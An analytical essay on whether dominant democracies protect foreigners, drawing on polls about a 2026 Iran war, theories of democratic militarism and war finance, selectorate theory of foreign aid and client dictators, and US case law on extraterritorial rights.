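The United States and Israel started a real war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* puts the death toll at more than 5,000 people across the Middle East. Iran had not started this war by killing Americans in the Persian Gulf, as it did in Sagan and Valentino's story, so the Americans surveyed had less reason to feel provoked.

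By July most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling the war and did not think it had been worth fighting, according to a Washington Post/Ipsos poll cited in i24NEWS's *US Senate rejects War Powers Resolution 49-47*. The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll (2026), which surveyed 1,019 adults between 17 and 20 July, found that 52 percent wanted the war to end at once, even if the United States had not achieved its objectives. About one in five supported using force to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That share rose slightly, to a quarter, in the poll's follow-up.

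The answers suggest that national interest drove these majorities at least as much as the deaths of Iranians did, so the majorities are not good evidence that voters protect outsiders. Six in ten respondents in the July poll thought the war had been more negative than positive for American interests, and only 15 percent thought the United States was winning. Respondents could think the war was bad for America without considering Iranian deaths. They might have had in mind dead soldiers, the cost of weapons or the price of petrol, as Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

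Some answers suggest concern for Iranians. Half of Democrats and a third of independents said the United States was responsible for some reparations to Iran, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Only one in four respondents thought the war was legal under American law, and only one in five thought it was legal under international law. But the rest will include people who weren't sure, and someone can object to an illegal war because the president bypassed Congress rather than out of concern for the people it kills.

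Opinion of the war also split along party lines. About two-thirds of Republicans approved of Trump's approach in the Washington Post/Ipsos poll. Between the two Maryland surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, even if it took a war, rose from 46 to 52 percent. Republicans and Democrats were judging a war with the same death toll, so the toll alone cannot explain the gap between them, though they may have heard different things about it or given it different weight.

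The National Interest attributes Americans' opposition to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan largely to American deaths, although more Iraqis and Afghans died. If opposition to the Iran war has similar causes, it fits Kant's argument well, and a quick victory with few American losses might have been popular even if it had killed just as many Iranians.

### What a survey can reveal about leaders

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read different versions of a story, so it can show how one change affects their answers. Carpenter and Montgomery can be fairly confident that the moral question lowered support for the strike, since the groups should otherwise have been alike. The method is much less reliable for predicting how many people would support a strike in a real war. Sagan and Valentino concede that a news story cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, and they conclude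 that their test is conservative because real wartime anger would increase support. But a real war could also reduce support, because voters would see pictures of burned children, while survey respondents only read the number 100,000.

Predicting a president's decision from voters' answers is harder still. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons during a war. But even if voters would allow a nuclear strike, a president may have his own reasons not to order one. Leaders may also think differently from the public. "Atomic Aversion", an early experiment, suggested that elites don't differ dramatically from the public on nuclear weapons, but later research found significant gaps.

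Public opposition can also fail to stop a war the president wants. Most Americans opposed the Iran war by July 2026, but they had no national election until the congressional elections in November. Even then they could not vote Trump out, because only Congress was on the ballot and he can't run for president again.

The experiments also make the first of the three conditions look easier to meet than it is. Every respondent knew from the story how many civilians would die and that the killing was deliberate. Voters may never learn that much about a secret drone strike. If they did, they might well object more than Sagan and Valentino's respondents. No American soldier's life would have depended on the strike, so voters would lose their best excuse for accepting civilian deaths when machines do the fighting.

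## When does democracy make a strong state more aggressive?

Political scientists have described several ways elections and public debate can push a strong state towards using force, often because the burden falls on people other than the voters. Voters also have less reason to oppose a war when machines do the fighting.

### A war the median voter can afford

Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), agrees with Kant that voters care what a war will cost them. But he thinks a war may cost voters in a rich democracy very little, because such a state fights with aircraft, satellites and missiles and sends few of its citizens into danger. Caverley called this kind of war "an exercise in check-writing" in an interview (Holland 2014, *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*).

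Caverley's theory is about the *median voter*, the person in the middle of the income distribution, whose support a politician needs to win a majority. This voter earns less than the average because a few very large incomes pull the average up. If people with higher incomes pay more tax, the rich pay most of the cost of a war, and the median voter pays less than an equal share but gets as much security from it as anyone else. Economists call it *moral hazard* when people take more risks because someone else bears part of the cost.

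Suppose a country of 100 million households is considering a small war, and each household values the extra security at $300. If infantry did most of the fighting, the war would cost $50 billion, an average of $500 per household, but the median household would pay only $200 in tax towards it. The war would also kill 5,000 soldiers, so each household would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing someone. If the median voter considers such a death as bad as losing $10 million, the risk is equivalent to losing $500. If machines replaced most of the soldiers, the bill would rise to $60 billion, of which she would pay $240, but only 50 soldiers would die, so the risk would be equivalent to losing $5.

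| Per household | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra security | $300 | $300 |
| Median voter's tax | $200 | $240 |
| Median voter's risk of losing someone | $500 | $5 |
| **Median voter's net gain** | **−$400** | **+$55** |
| Average household's net gain | −$700 | −$305 |

Automation turns the median voter from an opponent of the war into a supporter, even though the country still loses by it. Her support also depends on the tax system. If every household paid an equal share of the $60 billion, she would pay $600 and still oppose the war. Her choice would be the same whether the war killed 200 foreigners or 20,000, because she counts only her own costs.

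Caverley summarised his evidence in a debate about the book with Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*. In surveys from 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to support higher military spending. Democracies that spent heavily on equipment relative to the size of their forces were also more likely to try to change the international status quo by force, a pattern he did not find among non-democracies. Caverley also notes that democracies took part in 43 percent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009, compared with less than 15 percent of new interventions between 1960 and 1989. This is weak evidence, because the number of democracies grew greatly between the two periods.

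David Lake objected that the economic theory behind the argument does badly when economists test it on other policies. Poorer voters also pay sales and payroll taxes, and the rich can influence policy through campaign donations. He expects autocracies to be even more aggressive than democracies, since a dictator can tax and conscript the poor while his supporters keep the gains.

Elizabeth Saunders, another contributor, distinguishes two versions of Caverley's claim. In the strong version, voters whom a war barely affects push their leaders to fight. In the weak version, these voters stop paying attention and let their leaders do as they like. She finds the weak version more plausible, because most voters know little about foreign policy and take their opinions from politicians. Caverley concedes that voters rarely start wars, but replies that leaders who want one still have to keep voters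 content, and machines make this easier. If the weak version is right, force that burdens voters little removes part of the advantage that Kant claimed for republics, but doesn't make a democracy worse than a dictatorship.

The Iran war does not fit Caverley's argument easily. Republic World's *House Republicans Narrowly Approve $95 Billion Package For Iran War And Trump Priorities* reported that 18 American service members had died by July 2026, after nearly five months of war. That is far fewer than died in Vietnam, yet the war was unpopular. Army Times' *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war* (2026) described a steep rise in fuel and food prices since the fighting began. Higher prices affect poorer households at least as much as rich ones, and replacing soldiers with machines does not lower them. A war that kills few soldiers can therefore still be expensive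 for the median voter, although in this case voters learned of the expense only after the war had started.

### Wars on credit

In Caverley's account, the median voter pays at least some tax for war, but Sarah Kreps argues in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that American governments have mostly stopped taxing voters for wars. Linda Bilmes writes in a roundtable on the book (Rovner, Bilmes and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 32*) that taxes rose for every major American war from 1812 to Vietnam. For Iraq and Afghanistan, the government borrowed the money and cut taxes during the wars.

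Kreps thinks taxes make people ask what they are paying for. People can't picture a trillion dollars, she writes in *Just Put it On Our Tab* (War on the Rocks), but they can make sense of their own budgets. When she asked 350 Americans in 2014 what the war in Afghanistan had cost, their guesses ran from $1 million to $10 trillion. Taxes also draw legislators' attention to the cost of a war. Bilmes found that Congress's tax committees held many hearings on the costs of Korea and Vietnam but barely discussed the costs of the post-2001 wars.

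*Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) used survey experiments in the United States and Britain to test whether the way a government pays for a war affects public support for it. People were less opposed to a war when the government borrowed to pay for it than when it raised taxes, regardless of the type of war or the party they supported. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* reports that war taxes reduced support by around 15 percent.

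The experiments are good evidence that taxes affect opinion, but they don't show that borrowing caused the long wars after 2001. By Kreps's own account, people accept taxes for a war that threatens their way of life and resist them for a limited war far away. A government may therefore borrow because it knows voters don't value the war enough to pay for it. Borrowing was also unusually cheap. According to Bilmes, the American national debt tripled after 2001, yet the share of the budget spent on interest fell from 11 to 7 percent.

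Paul Poast doubts that any of this is new. The United States fought the Apache and the Sioux for decades in the nineteenth century without war taxes. A government can pay for a small enough campaign from its ordinary budget, without a special loan.

Automated wars could resemble the Iran war, which cost each American little. *US House approves $95B Republican budget plan for Iran war* (Turan, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in July put the cost at $37.5 billion, which is about $110 for each American and less than 4 percent of that year's defence budget. Voters would also have had trouble working out the war's cost from the president's request to Congress for $87.6 billion. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (Park, 2026) estimates that only about a third of the money was for the war, and the rest included new weapons programmes, farm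 aid and a railway station.

However, funding the Iran war with debt did not completely shield it from scrutiny. The House passed its $95 billion budget plan by only 216 to 214, and conservatives were uneasy that it contained no cuts to pay for the spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers in both parties were worried about adding to a national debt of $39 trillion. The war was perhaps too controversial to hide, and quieter operations would attract less scrutiny.

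### Whose lives are at risk

A democracy can also protect its soldiers by fighting in ways that put foreigners in more danger. Suppose a gunman fires on a patrol from a block of flats. The patrol can search the building room by room and perhaps lose three soldiers, or it can call in an air strike and perhaps kill the families on the other floors. Voters at home will hear the names of the soldiers. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this way of fighting *risk-transfer war*. (Downes's argument about desperate democracies concerns deliberate attacks on civilians, but here nobody needs to want the families dead.)

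Caverley gives an early example from France's war in Algeria. Between 1955 and 1957 France increased its forces there two and a half times, to 450,000, and its spending nearly eightfold. Many of the soldiers were conscripts, but the army kept most of them away from the worst fighting. Local recruits made up 90 percent of the units that had to pacify the countryside, so Algerians on both sides faced much of the danger.

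Wealthy democracies have since relied more on firepower. In the 2016 roundtable, Caverley reported that aircraft released about one bomb or missile for every six soldiers on the ground in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2015 campaign in Iraq and Syria, they released about six and a half for every soldier.

These numbers show that democracies replace soldiers with firepower, but they don't measure how many civilians died as a result. The 2015 ratio is high partly because Iraqi and Kurdish troops did most of the ground fighting. A guided bomb may also kill fewer people than a battle for the same street. Commanders also have a selfish reason to avoid harming civilians. Caverley cites research by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, which found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, partly because they harm more bystanders.

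### Leaders who need a war, and how they sell it

An unpopular war gives an elected leader a reason to keep fighting. For example, a president who makes peace now might have a 10 percent chance of re-election. If he widens the war, he might have a 30 percent chance of a victory that gets him re-elected and a 70 percent chance of a disaster that ends his career. The gamble may be terrible for the country and worse for the people he bombs, but it triples his chance of staying in office. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*.

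Proving that any particular leader did this is hard, because a leader who fights on may honestly expect to win. There is better evidence that politicians respond to what voters want. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament read randomly varied information about public opinion and then considered a crisis. They were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and thought that going against the public would seriously damage them politically.

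That responsiveness can also shorten a war. Army Times expected the vote on funding the Iran war to be difficult for Republicans because congressional elections were only months away. Dictators also gamble in war. A defeated dictator may lose his life as well as his office, so he has even more reason than an elected leader to fight on.

Leaders who need the public's consent also have a reason to exaggerate threats. The standard example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) argues that President Bush and his top officials had been determined to change Iraq's regime since early 2001. He also argues that the claims they later used to justify war were greatly exaggerated and in some respects baseless. In a marketplace of ideas, open debate is supposed to expose bad arguments before anyone acts on them. Information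 that discredited many of the claims already existed, but Kaufmann thinks the administration withheld or manipulated enough of it to win the debate.

Others accept that the debate failed but disagree about why. *Militarized Patriotism (2007)* rejects the two usual explanations, the president's power over information and public fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Alarums and Excursions* argues that a very powerful state spreads the burden of an expansive foreign policy so thinly that few groups organise against it, while the groups that benefit have a strong incentive to promote fear. This explanation would apply especially well to a dominant power.

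Dictators lie about threats too, and journalists in their countries can't contradict them. Americans learned fairly soon after the invasion that the claims about the threat from Iraq were false. That might make them less likely to believe the next false claim, but it came too late for the Iraqis whom the war had already killed.

Leaders sometimes don't need to exaggerate a threat to go to war, because voters believe in the cause. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* (1983), Michael Doyle argues that the principles that keep liberal states at peace with each other also make them imprudent towards other states. Liberal states respect each other because they regard each other's governments as representing free citizens. They don't think dictatorships deserve the same respect, so they are quicker to suspect them and to feel entitled to intervene. His survey of wars goes back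 to the 1790s and includes a long history of liberal imperialism. In *Liberal internationalism*, he concludes that liberal states have "discovered liberal reasons for aggression".

This fits the finding by Tomz and Weeks that people are more willing to use force against states that violate human rights. But moral beliefs can also restrain voters. *A Matter of Principle* reports an experiment in which Americans supported an intervention significantly more when the local population consented to it, even if the mission was cheap and likely to succeed. Voters who care about consent might refuse to back a war that the local people don't want, but they usually learn what those people want from politicians, who regularly claim that the locals welcome American troops.

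### Do democracies choose their wars more carefully?

The main argument against all this is that elected leaders avoid wars they don't expect to win because they can lose office over a failed war, as Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue in *Democracies at War* (2002). If so, democracies should win most of the wars they fight. Caverley, citing Reiter and Stam, reports that estimates of their success rate in wars between states run as high as 93 percent. Data from Downes, who is sceptical of the theory, put the rate at 62 percent for democracies and 40 percent for other states.

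Even the lower figure is a substantial advantage, though democracies do no better than other states against insurgencies abroad. But a high success rate is good for a democracy's voters, not necessarily for anyone else. A state can win nearly all its wars by choosing only weak opponents. Caverley warns that an aggressive democracy may win many expensive wars "for trivial stakes".

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks compares autocracies and argues that an autocrat is cautious if powerful people in his regime can remove him for a foolish war. Civilian regimes of this kind start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while personal dictators who answer to nobody, such as Saddam Hussein, start more. Saunders takes this and similar research to suggest that democracies and at least some autocracies behave alike in war.

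A dominant democracy is probably less likely to start wars than a dominant personal dictatorship. It is much less certain that it is less likely to do so than a dictatorship whose party elite can dismiss the leader. This matters for the argument about AI because supporters of a democratic lead mostly see China as the rival, and there a party has long ruled but Xi Jinping has gathered a great deal of personal power.

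### What changes when few soldiers die

Caverley's mechanism grows stronger almost by definition when a war kills few of the attacker's people, as the median voter example shows. Crusades should become easier too, because voters who wouldn't send 5,000 soldiers to die for a distant country's freedom may be happy to send drones. How a government pays for a war also matters more, because money is the main cost left for voters to notice.

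Wars that seem to demand nothing of voters could either increase or reduce threat inflation. A leader needs a smaller scare to justify such a war, and fewer people will bother to check his claims. But if voters don't need persuading, he also has less reason to lie to them.

Risk transfer should become weaker. A commander with no soldiers near the block of flats doesn't have to choose between soldiers' lives and those of the families inside. He can keep a drone overhead until the families leave, and if the gunman shoots it down, he has lost only a machine. But commanders may not use this freedom to be more careful.

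An automated war would kill few voters' relatives, so it would be less likely to lose an elected leader the next election. He would have less need to gamble for resurrection, which means prolonging or escalating a losing war in the hope that victory will keep him in office, but he would also be under less pressure to stop. *Democratic Militarism* suggests that low casualties help explain why the United States and its allies could fight for so long in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. An automated war could also go on for years because nobody at home minds it enough to end it.

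The caution that Reiter and Stam describe would weaken the most, because it depends on the fear of losing, and a dominant power could expect to beat almost any state it attacked.

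## Why do elected governments support compliant autocrats abroad?

A dominant power can often get what it wants from a country by paying or arming its ruler instead of attacking. Elected governments have made many such arrangements with dictators. In 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had the backing of an elected parliament and had nationalised the oil industry. American presidents then supported the Shah's dictatorship until the revolution of 1979.

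According to selectorate theory, an elected leader who serves his own voters faithfully can have a good reason to prefer a foreign dictator to a foreign democrat. This explanation does not require hypocrisy or fear of the Soviet Union.

### Why a dictator's supporters are cheap

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues 2005; first published 2003) assumes that leaders want to stay in office, and classifies governments by two numbers. The *selectorate*, S, is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, so S was large, but W was tiny because he depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001, *Political Competition and Economic Growth*).

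Leaders can reward their supporting coalition with private goods, which only its members get, such as government contracts or protection from the law. They can also provide public goods, such as clean water or national security, which benefit everyone.

A simplified version of the model shows how S and W affect loyalty. Suppose the government has revenue R, and a challenger promises to divide all of it among the members of his own winning coalition. Each member would get R/W. But the challenger can pick his coalition from the whole selectorate, so a supporter who defects to him has only a W/S chance of a place in it. The expected gain from defecting is R/W × W/S, which equals R/S. The incumbent can keep each supporter by paying slightly more than that, and can keep the whole coalition for about R × W/S. With revenue of $1 billion, the costs look like this:

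| | S | W | Challenger's promise to each member | Chance of a place | Cost of keeping the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with rigged elections | 1,000,000 | 100 | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Military junta | 200 | 100 | $10 million | 1 in 2 | $500 million |
| Democracy | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $2,000 | 1 in 2 | $500 million |

The dictator's supporters stay loyal for about $1,000 each because a new ruler would almost certainly replace them, so he can keep nearly the whole budget for himself. The elected leader has to spend half of it, and public goods win him more support than the same amount in cash. If $500 million would buy clean water that each person values at $1,500, his supporters would rather have the water than $1,000 each. The dictator's supporters would also prefer the water, but he has no reason to spend $500 million on it when he can keep their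 loyalty for $100,000 in total.

Buying the loyalty of real generals and security chiefs costs far more than $1,000. Jessica Weeks, whose work on autocracies and war came up earlier, objects that they often have power of their own and would keep it if the leader fell. If so, they are less loyal and more expensive to buy than the theory assumes.

The theory attributes the difference to institutions rather than to the leader's character. As king of Belgium, Leopold II had to work with an elected parliament, but he also ruled the Congo as his private possession. There, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write, he needed only the Force Publique, the armed force that helped him extract the colony's wealth. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium, and the Belgian parliament took the colony from him only in 1908, after an international scandal.

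### Buying a policy from a foreign ruler

An elected leader has too many supporters to enrich them all with loot from abroad. He does better with policies that benefit millions of voters at once, such as securing a military base, a reliable supply of oil or an agreement to hold back migrants. A foreign ruler who grants one of these may anger his own people, and the more of them he has to compensate, the higher the price of the concession.

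Suppose a dominant democracy wants a base in one of two small countries, each with two million adults. Each adult would dislike the base as much as losing $200. One country has an elected leader who needs a million voters, so he has to provide public services worth $200 to each of them. If these services cost $200 a head, the base costs $200 million. The other country has a dictator who needs 100 supporters. If they mind the base only as much as everyone else does, he can compensate them with a total of $20,000. Even if they fear riots and demand $500,000 each, the base costs $50 million.

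The dominant democracy's leader needs the support of 50 million voters, each of whom values the base at $3. Their combined value of $150 million is more than enough to buy the base from the dictator, but too little to buy it from the democrat. If these voters pay the dictator's whole price, each pays $1 and has a net gain of $2. The dictator's people lose the equivalent of $400 million, but almost none of them had to agree to the deal.

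The elected leader now has a stake in the dictatorship. If a revolution turned the dictator's country into a democracy, the price of the base would rise to $200 million, and his voters would lose a deal worth $100 million to them. He would therefore gain from spending part of that $100 million on riot police and informers for the dictator, even if he dislikes repression.

The Philippines is a partial example of an autocrat granting what an elected legislature later refused. Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled as a dictator from 1972 until he fell in 1986, let the United States keep large bases there and received American aid and support. In 1991 the elected Senate voted 12 to 11 against a new treaty on the bases. But the end of the Cold War had made the bases less valuable to the United States, which might have paid more for them ten years earlier. Elected Philippine governments have since let American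 forces back in because they fear China. So a democracy may sell a concession cheaply, or give it away, if its voters want it.

### What donors get for their aid

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models foreign aid as a trade for policy concessions. Leaders are likely to give aid if they depend on a large coalition of supporters and can extract valuable concessions. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) examines the aid that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, gave between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries with small winning coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Countries with large coalitions were the least likely to get any, but those that did received more, which makes sense if their leaders charge more for concessions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that aid helps the leaders on both sides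 and harms the recipient's citizens, but not the donor's.

Many dictatorships are poor, so even a purely charitable donor would help them, which makes these results harder to interpret. Donors' motives also vary. Greene and Licht argue that among ministers who favour international engagement, those on the left prefer to help the neediest countries, while those on the right put more weight on trade. If they are right, how a dominant democracy uses its aid would depend partly on who won the last election.

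Temporary membership of the UN Security Council gives a better test of whether donors pay for policies. Ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries for two-year terms, so a country's vote suddenly becomes more valuable when it joins, although its people are no poorer. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, found that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent when it joins the council, and UN aid by 8 percent. The rise is larger in years with important diplomatic events. Aid falls again when the country leaves, which would be strange if donors were responding to need.

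According to Global Policy Forum, the typical developing country on the UN Security Council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States, and American aid to some members rose by as much as 170 percent during crises. This is strong evidence that Washington pays for influence, but it doesn't show that dictators accept less money for it than democratic leaders do.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later compared council members with similar countries that had not won a seat. Over the two-year term and the two years after it, the members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent relative to the others, according to Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. The members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the effects were worst in countries that were already undemocratic. Countries that win a seat may differ from those that don't in ways the comparison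 missed, and $16 million seems too little to shrink an economy by that much. But the pattern is consistent with the theory.

Aid can harm a dictator's subjects by paying for their repression. A ruler who fears a revolution can try to appease people with better public services or restrict the freedoms of assembly and information that help them organise. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that his choice depends partly on where his money comes from. If he relies on taxes, he needs people to work, and they work better when they can communicate and move around freely. Oil revenue and foreign aid reach him even if the economy stagnates, so he can afford to suppress these freedoms. The money for the base in the example could help the dictator silence people who object to the base.

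### Democracy after intervention

In *Intervention and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) argue that foreign interventions should be understood through the policies the intervening leader needs from the target country to stay in power at home. Intervening governments often promise to bring democracy, but a new democracy would answer to its own voters, who may not want those policies. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs compared each target country's level of democracy after an intervention with an estimate of what it would have been without one. Intervention did little to improve democracy and often reduced it, including when the intervening state was a democracy.

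Estimates for the Cold War suggest that a country's level of democracy fell by about a third in the five years after a superpower intervened, whether it was the United States or the Soviet Union. This result counts against the expectation that a dominant democracy will spread its own institutions. However, both superpowers were competing for allies, and a dominant power with no serious rival might behave differently.

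A foreign power's failure to create a democracy is also weak evidence that it didn't want one. The United States spent years organising elections in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Taliban still took back Kabul in 2021. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. They found that even interveners who sponsored elections and other democratic reforms had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some earlier experience of representative government.

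Much of the evidence has two rival explanations. According to selectorate theory, interveners often don't want a democracy, while Downes and Monten show that those who do usually can't build one. Iran in 1953 fits selectorate theory better, because the intervention strengthened a monarch at the expense of an elected parliament, while Iraq after 2003 fits Downes and Monten better. The average result for all interventions doesn't show how many cases fit each explanation.

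### Is the size of the coalition what matters?

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) criticizes the statistics in the original book. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or some other part of democracy, such as a free press, explains why they provide more public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues said they had controlled for democracy, but they had replaced each country's democracy score with the part of it that coalition size could not predict. This attributed everything the two measures had in common to coalition size, so the estimate for coalition size was the same as if they had left democracy out.

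When Clarke and Stone put the actual scores back in, 33 of the book's 70 results either stopped being statistically significant or became significant in the opposite direction. For example, the book reported that governments with larger coalitions spent more, but the corrected estimate was that they spent less. The book's estimate of how much coalition size reduced illiteracy was about three times the corrected one. The measure of coalition size (W) was also crude, with only five possible values. When Clarke and Stone tried a measure they thought more appropriate, only 2 of 29 results supported the theory.

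In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), the theory's creators, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, accepted the criticism of their method but stood by their conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty technique, controlling for other aspects of democracy, and found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. However, they were defending their own theory, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure the parts of democracy other than coalition size.

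A newer measure of W is somewhat less crude. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) introduced it in *A new indicator of coalition size*, using data from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. It generally outperformed eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide, even in comparisons of only democracies or only non-democracies. That makes it less likely that W is just another name for democracy. This test, too, came from the theory's creators, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

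A V-Dem policy brief reports that Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2025) found that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer, whereas selectorate theory expects leaders with small coalitions to stay in office longest. Both can be true, because a democracy may outlast dozens of prime ministers. But a dominant state that wants dependable concessions should care how long the regime lasts as well as how long the leader does, and by that measure a dictator may be an unreliable partner. The United States lost such a partner in 1979, when the Iranian revolution overthrew the Shah.

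The statistical dispute matters less for the argument about foreign deals, because most of the disputed results concern what governments do for their own people. Even if a free press or independent courts explain why a foreign democracy is expensive to buy, the elected leader of the dominant state still has a reason to prefer a dictator. The deal requires only that the foreign ruler can ignore most of the people it harms and that the elected leader's voters like what they get from it.

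### Why Germany and Japan were different

After the Second World War, the United States had almost complete control of Japan and shared the occupation of Germany. It could have installed obedient dictators, but instead it helped build two lasting democracies. These cases are the best evidence for the view that a dominant democracy would treat outsiders well, and anyone who expects the opposite has to explain them.

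Downes and Monten's conditions explain why the attempts succeeded. Both countries were industrialised and fairly homogeneous, and both had held competitive elections before they became dictatorships. But these conditions don't explain why Washington wanted the two countries to be democracies.

Selectorate theory can explain why the United States supported democracy in West Germany. Washington mainly wanted an ally against the Soviet Union, which most West Germans also feared. Konrad Adenauer could therefore bring his country into NATO and still win elections, so the United States didn't have to compensate millions of angry voters. A prosperous democracy was also a more useful ally than a poor dictatorship.

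Japan was a harder case. Huge crowds protested against a revised security treaty with the United States in 1960. The treaty survived, but the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, had to resign. Around that time, the CIA secretly funded conservative Japanese politicians who supported the alliance. So although American leaders accepted elections in Japan and never tried to restore a dictatorship, they did worry about what Japanese voters might refuse them.

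This explanation may fit the evidence too easily. If we count every friendly dictatorship as proof that concessions are harder to get from democracies, and every friendly democracy as proof that its voters happened to agree, no case could count against the theory. To test it, we need to predict in advance which concessions a public will oppose. Opinion polls could often show this, and West Germans did fear the Soviet Union. But many of the American officials who planned the occupations also believed that democracy would make another war less likely, and their beliefs may have mattered as much as how easily they could get concessions.

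### Elections that reward repression

If the theory holds, elections can work perfectly at home and still reward the repression of outsiders. In the example, nobody in the dominant democracy rigs a vote, takes a bribe or deceives the public. The voters pay $1 for something worth $3 and re-elect the leader who arranged it. They may know how the dictator treats his people, and they could stop the payments, but they have no self-interested reason to object. Honest reporting and a fairer electoral system would change nothing unless the voters also cared about the people he rules.

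Voters might reject the deal even if paying for someone's torture bothered them only a little, because each of them gains only $2 in the example. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep the worst details quiet and to describe the dictator as a reformer or as the only alternative to chaos.

The theory does not imply that outsiders would do better under a dominant dictatorship. A dictator with a small coalition can reward it with captured land, mines and money, so the theory predicts that he will plunder other countries more often than a democracy would. Downes found that wars of conquest are among those in which states most often attack civilians. A dominant dictatorship could also support brutal clients. However, the theory gives reason to doubt that a state which answers to its own citizens will want other governments to answer to theirs.

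Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans for a democratic lead in AI both depend on offering foreign governments a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their cooperation. A ruler who needs only 100 supporters could accept very little in return for giving up his country's right to develop AI. If the democratic coalition gave him surveillance software and armed drones, he might then need fewer police and soldiers to stay in power, so he would accept even less for his next concession. Vaccines and cheap electricity would do his people more good, but he would have less reason to ask for them.

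A dominant power would be in a strong position to insist on reform. After the Soviet Union collapsed, African dictators could no longer threaten to change sides, and Western donors pressed many of them to hold multiparty elections. Some lost and left office. A country that led the world in AI could put even more pressure on its clients, but its elected leader would have little incentive to do so if he expected a freer client to refuse what his voters wanted.

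## Do constitutional and human rights protect people outside the country?

Voters who profit from a deal with a dictator, or who lose nothing in a drone war, have little reason to protect outsiders. Rights might protect them, because a judge can enforce a right even if most voters object. But the outsider first has to hold the right. Lawyers call a right *extraterritorial* if it applies to what a state does outside its own territory. The United States, the European Convention on Human Rights and Germany each use a different test for whether a right applies abroad. The United States is the only one of the three with a realistic chance of dominating AI, and it protects outsiders least.

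### The American test: citizenship and control

In *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), the Supreme Court refused *habeas corpus*, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, to 21 Germans in a prison in occupied Germany. An American military commission in China had convicted them of helping Japan to go on fighting after Germany surrendered. The justices refused partly for practical reasons. As the Supreme Court (2008) later recounted, bringing the men to a hearing would have required ships, guards, lodging and rations, and would have damaged commanders' prestige at a sensitive time. Justice Robert Jackson also warned that if the Fifth Amendment protected the whole world, the rest of the Bill of Rights would too, and guerrilla fighters could demand free speech and the right to bear arms from the army occupying their country.

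In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a suspected trafficker's homes in Mexico. American drug agents, working with Mexican police, had searched the homes without a warrant while he was in custody in the United States. The amendment protects "the people", which Chief Justice William Rehnquist took to mean members of the national community and others with a substantial connection to the country. He found no such connection, since the suspect was in the United States only because the police had just brought him there.

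Outsiders did best in the Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Foreign prisoners at the American naval base in Guantanamo Bay asked for habeas corpus, and the government replied that the base belonged to Cuba. Five of the nine justices accepted that Cuba was the formal sovereign, but held that complete American control was enough. Otherwise the government could escape the Constitution by choosing where to put its prisoners. Their *functional* test considers

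1. the prisoner's citizenship and status, and how carefully the government established that status,
2. where the government captured and held him, and
3. the practical obstacles to giving him a hearing.

Colangelo (2012) points out that this leaves unclear when habeas corpus reaches prisoners held elsewhere abroad. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to extend it to foreigners held at the Bagram base in Afghanistan, partly because the base was in a war zone. The prisoners said, however, that American forces had captured them in other countries and brought them there.

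The ruling also doesn't protect people whom the government kills without detaining them. It may even give the government a slight reason to prefer a drone strike to a capture, since a prisoner can challenge the detention in court.

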